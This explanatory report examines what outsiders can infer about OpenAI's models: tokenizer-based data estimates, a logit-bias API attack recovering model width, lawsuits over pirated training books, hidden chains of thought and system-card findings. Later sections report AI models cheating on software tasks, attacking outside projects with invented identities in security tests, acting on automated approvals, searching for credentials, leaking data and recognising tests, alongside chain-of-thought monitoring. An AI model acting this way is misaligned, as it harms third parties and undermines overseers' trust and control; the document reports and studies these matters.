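Two merges have narrowed the share of English to between 33% and 57%. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives an inequality for every pair it was chosen over. Hayase and colleagues didn't have OpenAI's sample, so they counted pairs in public collections of text. Those counts are slightly off, so some of the inequalities contradict each other. Their program looks for the mixture that violates the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

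The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves on known mixtures. With ten languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for random guesses. The typical error was larger, about 1.3 points, for mixtures of books, web pages, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, because different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages rose to about 1.7 points when the tokenizers were trained on general web pages but the pairs were counted in Wikipedia. This test is probably the best guide to the method's accuracy on OpenAI's tokenizers, since nobody outside the company knows how closely the public text used for the counts resembles OpenAI's sample.

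Hayase and colleagues estimated that the sample of text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which OpenAI reused for GPT-4, was 62.6% code and 3.2% text in languages other than English. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, they estimated a non-English share of 39.0%, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1% of the sample and French the largest at 2.9%. The change fits OpenAI's description of GPT-4o as better at non-English languages.

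These percentages describe the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which need not match the text it used to train the model. For example, OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3 but trained GPT-3 on a much broader mixture that included two large book datasets. A developer may also design a tokenizer with later models in mind. The 62.6% figure suggests that OpenAI expected its models to handle a lot of code, but it doesn't show that code made up most of GPT-4's training data.

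Estimates based on a tokenizer can differ greatly from the makeup of the model's training data, as they did for Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta reported that 4.5% of the model's training data was books and 82% came from two web collections. Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages from its tokenizer. They suspected that Meta had built the tokenizer from a different mixture, but their method may also mistake some web prose for books. For GPT-2's tokenizer, the method estimated that 15.4% of the sample was books, although OpenAI had collected that text from web links. The estimates for languages and code are more reliable than those for books.

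### Measuring a model's width through the API

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the width of several OpenAI models by sending them ordinary paid requests. Their method relies on the last step of a model's calculation. A transformer turns the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of numbers as long as the model is wide. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary:

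scores = W × hidden vector

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each response has about 100,000 scores. But the model calculates all of them from a much shorter hidden vector. If the vector had only two numbers, every set of scores would be a combination of the same two columns of W, and any third response would be a mixture of two different earlier ones. With a width of 2,048 numbers, this starts to happen after 2,048 responses. Researchers can therefore find the width by collecting responses until each new one is a mixture of those they already have. The width is then the rank of the matrix of responses.

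Computers round numbers, so the extra responses are never perfect mixtures. Carlini and colleagues instead calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop almost to zero. For five of the six open models tested, the result was within one of the correct width. The exception was the smallest GPT-2 model, which gave 757 instead of 768 because it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

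OpenAI's API didn't return all the scores. It gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already the likeliest. For each of the four:

token's score − top token's score = token's log probability − top token's log probability − B

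A researcher can repeat this for other groups of four to recover as many scores as needed. Finding a width of 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 scores for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about a million requests at four scores each.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
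| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five results were exactly right, so these widths are more certain than anything else outsiders have inferred about its closed models. Ada and Babbage have the same widths as the 350-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models in the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI had matched them to those models from their test scores, and the widths are good evidence that it was right.

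Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. They recovered the final matrix W for ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $4 and $12 respectively. They estimated that doing the same for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000 but didn't try, to keep the weights secure. They also deleted the data from their attacks. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness independently and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

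Knowing a model's width isn't enough to work out its size. Both gpt-oss models have a width of 2,880, but one has more than five times as many parameters as the other. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. One defence they had suggested was to stop customers from using the bias and the log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Restrictions like this also hurt researchers who use these settings to control what a model writes.

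### Memorised text

Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. With its lawsuit in December 2023, The New York Times (2023) filed 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing its articles with long stretches of the original wording. When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but weaker evidence of where OpenAI got it, because many websites may have copied or quoted the same article.

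Showing that a text was not in the data is much harder. In a separate case brought by authors, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 passages from the authors' books, most of them 32 words or shorter. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts designed to draw out the books, and the longest passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their answers, so these results show how often ChatGPT repeats the books but can't show how many of them OpenAI trained on.

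### Leaks about GPT-4 and estimates of training compute

The best-known figures for GPT-4's size come from leaks, none of which OpenAI has confirmed. In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. In June the programmer George Hotz described it as eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The following month the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account of a mixture-of-experts model. It reported 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token, and about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. That gives:

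total parameters ≈ 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.8 trillion

parameters used for each token ≈ 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 277 billion

SemiAnalysis also reported 13 trillion training tokens, and about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual precision. Readers can therefore calculate the training compute in two ways, here using the middle of each range:

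6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 34% ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The leaked figures are consistent with one another, but they may still be false, since whoever supplied them could have calculated some from the others.

People with better access have given these estimates some support. In a speech in March 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI described its models as networks of "up to trillions of parameters" and said that training a useful language model takes "hundreds of billions to tens of trillions" of words, by which it meant tokens. The case covers seven models released between 2020 and 2024, including GPT-4, but OpenAI didn't give a figure for any individual model. GPT-4 probably has around 1.8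 trillion parameters in total. Finer details, such as the number of experts, are less certain, and Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagreed about them.

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times GPT-3's. Epoch AI drew on the leaks for this estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute with one of the two calculations above if it has figures for the parameters and tokens, or for the hardware. If it has neither, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This comparison is the least reliable method, because a developer with better data or training methods can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI labels its estimates by how uncertain they are, from within a factor of about 3 to within a factor of about 30. For an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP in the least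 certain group, the true value could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

Such estimates can still be useful for comparing models. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. It attributed this to OpenAI focusing more on post-training a smaller model. If so, a newer GPT model doesn't necessarily take more compute than the one before it.

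### What the lawsuits have revealed

Several news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York for using their work without permission, as are authors including George R. R. Martin and John Grisham. The plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so they have learned things that no researcher could infer from a model. The public sees less, because much of the evidence in the published filings is redacted.

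The clearest result concerns Books1 and Books2, the two book datasets that OpenAI left unidentified in the GPT-3 paper. Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad suspected that the books came from a pirate library. In September 2026, more than six years after the paper, OpenAI confirmed this by stating in its brief that it had trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on compilations of books from LibGen. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting this, so there is no good reason to doubt it.

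According to the Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), an OpenAI employee first downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and others later downloaded more. OpenAI internally called the two compilations "Libgen1" and "Libgen2". The plaintiffs, who are authors, allege that OpenAI renamed them Books1 and Books2 in the GPT-3 paper to hide the piracy. The brief is one side's account, and most of the evidence it cites for this motive is hidden from the public. But readers could learn much less from the new names than from the old ones.

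The two sides also disagree about why OpenAI deleted the datasets in the summer of 2022. *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that OpenAI has backed away from its original explanation that it no longer used them. The Class Plaintiffs attribute the deletion to legal concerns and point out that OpenAI has never deleted any other training dataset.

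In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Another judge set the order aside in February 2026 as "clearly erroneous or contrary to law", Law360 reported, so the messages remain private. The renaming and the deletion make legal risk a more convincing explanation for OpenAI's silence about these two datasets, but they are weaker evidence of why it withheld GPT-4's data.

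OpenAI denies that it used material downloaded from LibGen to train any of the other five models in the case, which are the original GPT-4, the Turbo versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o with its smaller "mini" version. But it acknowledged that it had trained them on other public websites, including pages from Common Crawl, and that at least some of the authors' books, or parts of them, were on those sites. The authors allege that OpenAI also downloaded books from other sources, but the public version of their brief hides the sources' names.

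In its own brief, OpenAI also describes parts of its training process. For GPT-3, it developed a way to remove near-identical passages as well as exact copies. For later models, it also looked for phrases that recurred across many documents, such as a quotation that appears in hundreds of book reviews, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears often in its training data. OpenAI also uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is probably in a large collection, to check answers against a sample of training text as the model writes them. Another developer could learn something from this account, but it omits the settings and the amount of text each step removed.

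### The newspapers' search of the training data

The news publishers have searched some of the training data directly. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the data efficiently, and proposed that the publishers search it themselves. The court ordered OpenAI to set up a "sandbox". OpenAI had proposed that this be a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts would use OpenAI's laptops.

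News Plaintiffs (2026) later accused OpenAI of misleading the court. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, they argued that an OpenAI witness had admitted in April that the company could search its data and had already looked for their articles. The public version of the motion leaves out the testimony, so outsiders can't judge how clear the admission was. The court had not ruled on the motion when the parties filed their main briefs in September.

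According to the trade publication PPC Land, the publishers claim rights in more than 10.8 million works, and OpenAI's brief reports that, based on the searches, their experts say OpenAI used 6.3 million of them for training. The New York Times and the Daily News group seek a ruling without trial only on close matches, where at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Two independent reports of the same event would rarely meet both conditions, so a match is good evidence that OpenAI copied the article. However, the count can't show what share of the training data was news, because OpenAI hasn't published the total.

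OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases describes the sources of its training data only broadly. OpenAI used a filtered version of Common Crawl and built new datasets from "a wide variety of other websites". Both contained news articles, but OpenAI denied targeting news in particular. The publishers identified a more specific source, the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. PPC Land reports that OpenAI obtained it from the Linguistic Data Consortium under a licence for non-commercial language research, education and technology development. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained a particular model on the corpus.

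By late November 2026 both sides had filed their final briefs in the authors' case, but the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). More of the hidden evidence could become public if any of the claims go to trial. But the newest model in the case is GPT-4o mini, from 2024, so even a trial might reveal little about the data behind GPT-5 or GPT-6.

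## Reasoning models, 2024–2026: the hidden chain of thought

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and began to withhold part of what its models write. Before it answers, o1 produces a chain of thought in which it breaks the problem into steps, tries other approaches and corrects mistakes. OpenAI charges customers for this text but shows them only a model-written summary.

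The chain of thought greatly improved the results. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The announcement included the raw chain of thought for several sample problems, but users couldn't see it for their own questions.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for API customers, gives the length of the hidden text as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI bills these at the same rate as the answer. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so a reply with 20,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer costs about $1.02, including $1 for text the customer can't read. Customers can cap the number of tokens, but if the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, they pay and get no answer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s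 new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the invisible tokens "a frustrating detail".

### Distillation

OpenAI hid the chain of thought after weighing "multiple factors including user experience, competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring it, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. The company acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages.

The main competitive threat is distillation. A rival could send o1 thousands of hard problems and train its own model to reproduce the replies. Replies that include the full chain of thought are much more useful for teaching a model to reason than answers alone, because they contain the intermediate steps, false starts and corrections. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that showing the full chain of thought would lead to distillation by competitors,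 although power users wanted to see it (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*).

DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning in full, so from January 2025 rivals had another source of examples to copy, but examples from a stronger model are still more useful. Kahn (2026) notes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling leading models, including their reasoning steps.

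### What OpenAI has shown since o1

R1 prompted OpenAI to replace its brief overview of o3-mini's reasoning with a longer summary in February 2025. OpenAI told TechRadar (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*) that the model reviewed its raw chain of thought, removed unsafe content and simplified complex ideas. The summary could also appear in the user's own language. Some users complained that it was still only a summary.

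That August, OpenAI made the raw chain of thought available to anyone who ran its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advised developers not to show it to their own users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. OpenAI added that the models on its own servers would not offer raw reasoning "for the time being".

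In 2026, customers still couldn't see the raw chain of thought. GPT-5.5 customers could request a summary through the API, though for the latest models they might first have to verify their organisation. They could also receive the reasoning in encrypted form, which they couldn't read but could send back with the next request so that the model could continue from it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to the current models, describes new ways to control how much a model reasons but no way to see the raw text.

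OpenAI's closest American competitors have similar policies. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Inflation* that Google's Gemini 2.5 models return summaries of their reasoning and that Anthropic shows only part of Claude's. But OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, says in its guide *Reasoning Tokens* that most models and providers return the reasoning, and that OpenAI's o-series is an exception.

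### What users lose

A summary may be enough to tell whether the model understood the question, but it is much less useful for finding out why an answer is wrong. If a model uses an outdated tax threshold halfway through a long calculation, a reader with the full text can look for that line, but the summary may omit it. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the earliest summaries made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. The full text can also be incomplete, because a model can reach an answer partly through calculations that it never writes down.

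Customers also can't check what they paid for. A provider could add hidden tokens to raise the bill without improving the answer, a risk that *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls "token inflation". *CoIn* (2025) proposed an audit in which the provider commits to a record of the reasoning and an outside auditor checks samples of it for relevance to the answer. The audit detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

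Hoque and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could beat this audit by repeating blocks of genuine reasoning. Their most effective version would raise an honest $100 bill for reasoning to about $1,569. The audit fails because the provider supplies the evidence. Publishing the reasoning would only partly help, because a tokenizer can split the same text in more than one way. A provider could still overstate the token count by about 51% without failing a statistical test. These experiments aren't evidence that OpenAI has inflated its bills.

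A billing dispute began in July 2026, when a developer who runs chess games between language models started the thread *Gpt-5.6* on OpenAI's forum. For one chess move, the API had returned a four-character answer and reported 21,064 reasoning tokens, but 466,818 output tokens in total. The developer's invoices matched the larger figure. Other customers reproduced the discrepancy. GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in chunks, and they said the system seemed to add the running total to the bill again after each one.

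One customer's test had 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven chunks. If the chunks were equal, the running totals would add up to:

3,624 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) ÷ 7 = 14,496

Adding the 3,624 tokens of actual reasoning and 4 for the answer gives 18,124, exactly the total the API reported. This match is strong evidence of an accounting error, though the explanation comes from the customers. OpenAI's support staff asked for examples and escalated the report.

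The developer noticed the problem because two of OpenAI's figures contradicted each other. If both had been too high by the same amount, customers would have had only indirect evidence, such as how long the reply took. If they had been able to see the raw text, they could have counted the tokens themselves, at least approximately.

### Does monitoring require secrecy?

OpenAI replies that a chain of thought is more useful for safety if it is private and untrained. The argument for leaving it untrained is convincing. If OpenAI rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless, the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and behave just as badly, and people could no longer use the reasoning to spot the problem. OpenAI therefore tries to reward only the results, so the reasoning may contain things the company doesn't want users to read.

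Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid o1's chain of thought "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". A company can show text to users without training on it, but showing the chain of thought could still create such pressure. Embarrassing screenshots would give OpenAI a reason to clean up the reasoning, and users might rate answers partly on the reasoning they saw. If OpenAI then trained on those ratings, it would be training the chain of thought indirectly.

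This is a good reason not to show the raw text to everyone who uses ChatGPT. It is a weaker reason to withhold it from API customers, because OpenAI handled the problem differently for gpt-oss, where developers get the raw text and show their users a summary. Those developers can complain about ugly reasoning just as API customers could. But OpenAI's hosted models are more attractive targets for distillation, so competition probably explains the difference better than monitoring does.

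Hiding the chain of thought from users also doesn't guarantee that it isn't graded during training. OpenAI has reported grading chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's analysis of the consequences and mostly agreed with it. Another difficulty, according to Pachocki, is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

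OpenAI has given different reasons at different times. For example, another OpenAI developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, mentions only safety.

| Where OpenAI gave the reason | Reason for not showing the raw text |
|---|---|
| Announcement of o1, September 2024 | User experience, competitive advantage and monitoring, among others |
| Statement to TechRadar, February 2025 | The raw text is hard to understand |
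| OpenAI's developer guide | "For safety" |
| Pachocki's essay, September 2026 | Mainly to protect monitoring, and secondarily to prevent distillation |

These reasons are compatible, but the 2024 announcement didn't rank them, and outsiders can't check Pachocki's statement that monitoring was the bigger priority throughout.

### Who can read the raw text

The public knows what these chains of thought contain mainly from reports by OpenAI and a few outside evaluators. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

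METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, has had access to several models' reasoning. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its raw chain of thought and found that it cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, Sol could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Counting them as successes raised that figure to more than 270 hours.

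METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR understood this review to be about confidential information, and did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Sato, who works at METR, said it had removed some of the longer extracts of reasoning from the public version of an earlier report on GPT-5. The removals didn't affect that report's conclusions, but they left readers with less of the evidence.

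Other evaluators' access depends on the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. In 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo couldn't make the more useful comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, because it had never had access to Sol's reasoning. These details come from OpenAI's system card for Astra.

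In simulated security tests, Astra often asked for permission before taking certain steps but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The UK AI Security Institute read Astra's raw chain of thought and found that, in some of those cases, Astra had recognised the messages as automated. From Astra's actions alone, the institute could have mistaken these cases for misunderstandings.

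OpenAI also publishes results on monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, including from a model's reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that in 2025 about forty researchers, including Pachocki, asked developers to report such results in their system cards. The Astra card reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unwelcome result on the day it released the model.

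OpenAI has also released some of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Other researchers can examine the tests and run them on models whose reasoning they can see. They can't fully repeat OpenAI's measurements on its hosted models without the raw chains of thought, and some of the tests use private or restricted data.

The raw chain of thought may become less informative even for those who can read it. According to Kahn, The Information reported that part of Astra's network uses a "looped" design, which sends data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. This can save computing power, but the intermediate steps never become text. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

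Redwood Research has proposed that developers disclose how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the text. Its paper *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure of how many calculations a model can perform in sequence without writing anything down. In an ordinary transformer, that number depends partly on the number of layers, which OpenAI has not published for its flagship GPT models since GPT-3.

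## What OpenAI's system cards contain, 2023–2026

Customers can't read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, so much of what they know about a model's behavior comes from its system card. In 2023 the GPT-4 card was part of a technical report, but OpenAI now publishes its cards as separate documents. The GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, had reached about 247,000 characters by the end of that month, roughly the length of a short novel.

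### The GPT-6 Astra card

The card opens with a seven-point safety overview. Five points describe improvements or new safeguards. The other two are warnings that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

After a very short section on data and training, OpenAI describes how it handled Astra inside the company before release. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and used a system that monitored all work in which the model used tools and could alert staff to stop it. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI made it widely available to employees for coding. OpenAI tightened its controls after its models attacked Hugging Face that July, and paused any work that didn't yet comply with them.

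The next sections mostly cover ordinary use. OpenAI tested whether Astra gave disallowed answers on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content, with separate tests for users under 18. It based the test conversations on real traffic and chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that 10% of ordinary answers are unsafe. It ran the main tests without the filters used in its products, to measure the model alone. To test for factual errors, it used conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake.

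The robustness section covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For one test, OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of jailbreaks meant to get dangerous help with biology, violence and hacking, and measured the share that the tested model refused.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
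| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The attacking models were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so the set contains many attacks that work on Sol. The figures therefore don't show that Sol helps with 94% of dangerous biology requests. They probably also exaggerate Astra's improvement, because the attacks weren't designed to defeat Astra.

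Half of the attacks came from a model whose prompts OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. The card doesn't report results for that half separately. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of all the cybersecurity attacks, so even if every failure was in that half, it would still have refused 83% of the attacks there.

The alignment section mainly covers harm that a model causes without being asked to. In one test, Astra worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. It measured how often the model caused a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase. OpenAI ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when to ask the user first. Users get this policy by default.

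| Bad outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Astra did better than Sol both with and without the policy. Sol's overall rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it, which is how users get the models. The policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or any margins of error for this test, so readers can't tell whether a small difference, such as 3.4% against 3.0%, is due to chance.

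OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use, had Sol and Astra each redo the final step, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Outside groups tested Astra before release, and the card summarises their findings. The UK AI Security Institute put the model in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing identities to win developers' trust and get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra made such attacks in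 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often identified the setting as a possible simulation, so it might behave differently in a real one. Still, the institute found something that OpenAI had missed in its own test of a similar temptation, where Astra never attacked the forbidden target.

### The Preparedness Framework ratings

A large part of the card reports results under the Preparedness Framework. In early 2025, OpenAI's scorecard for o3-mini gave a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

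The 2026 cards use three categories, with High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. These ratings describe what the model can do, and OpenAI judges separately whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. A Critical rating therefore doesn't rule out a release, and it isn't directly comparable with a rating on the old scorecard.

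In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI tests for this with questions about laboratory work and bases its thresholds on experts' answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
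| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses some of these questions, so it may score low even when it knows the answers. Counting every refusal as correct gives a cautious upper estimate of its ability. This scoring choice determines the result on the test of knowledge that experts rarely write down, and puts Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, and adds that studies in real laboratories may change its conclusion. It gave a similar explanation in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where it admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice.

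A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses known flaws. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw named in the instructions, then used a different one it recalled. It succeeded 31.5% of the time on flaws that became public after its training data ended.

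The strongest evidence for the rating comes from a test at OpenAI's laboratory, where experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still gave Astra the higher rating and published both results.

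### The shrinking data passage

The section called "Model Data and Training" takes up about 1,100 of the Astra card's 247,000 characters, or under 0.5%. Most of it describes how reasoning models work in general. Only one sentence, of about 160 characters, is about the training data.

Earlier cards said a little more about training data. The o1 card mentioned public data, proprietary data from partnerships and datasets made in-house. The *o3 mini system card* mentioned only public and in-house data. For o3, OpenAI wrote a passage naming three broad sources, and repeated it almost word for word in the GPT-5 card, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

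| Model | Sources of training data named in its card |
|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | Public data, partnerships, in-house datasets |
| o3-mini, early 2025 | Public data, in-house datasets |
| o3, April 2025 | Public internet; outside partners; users, human trainers and researchers |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Same as o3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Same as o3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Same as o3 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Same as o3 |
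| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None |

The card for an updated version of GPT-5.6, dated 6 August 2026, still included the four-sentence passage on training data. Four weeks later, OpenAI cut the passage to one sentence in the card for Astra. The new card no longer discloses that OpenAI trains its models partly on what users provide. OpenAI also removed a statement that it uses classifiers to keep harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of the data. The removal doesn't mean that OpenAI stopped filtering such material, and the card includes no reason for the change.

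The older passage wasn't very informative either. Despite that passage, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 on disclosure of how it acquired o3's data. OpenAI's *deep research system card* is more specific, disclosing that the company made new browsing datasets to train that product.

The omission matters for safety as well as copyright. In the Astra card's overview, OpenAI attributes some of the model's better alignment to changes, including changes to the composition of its pre-training data. It doesn't describe them, so other developers can't try them and outside researchers can't check whether they helped.

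### Safeguards and known failures

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers contain far more than the system cards about how OpenAI made its models. But OpenAI wrote those papers before it sold access to the models, and they contain little about safeguards. The Astra card describes several layers of safeguards. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. Other classifiers check the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to write something harmful. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts.

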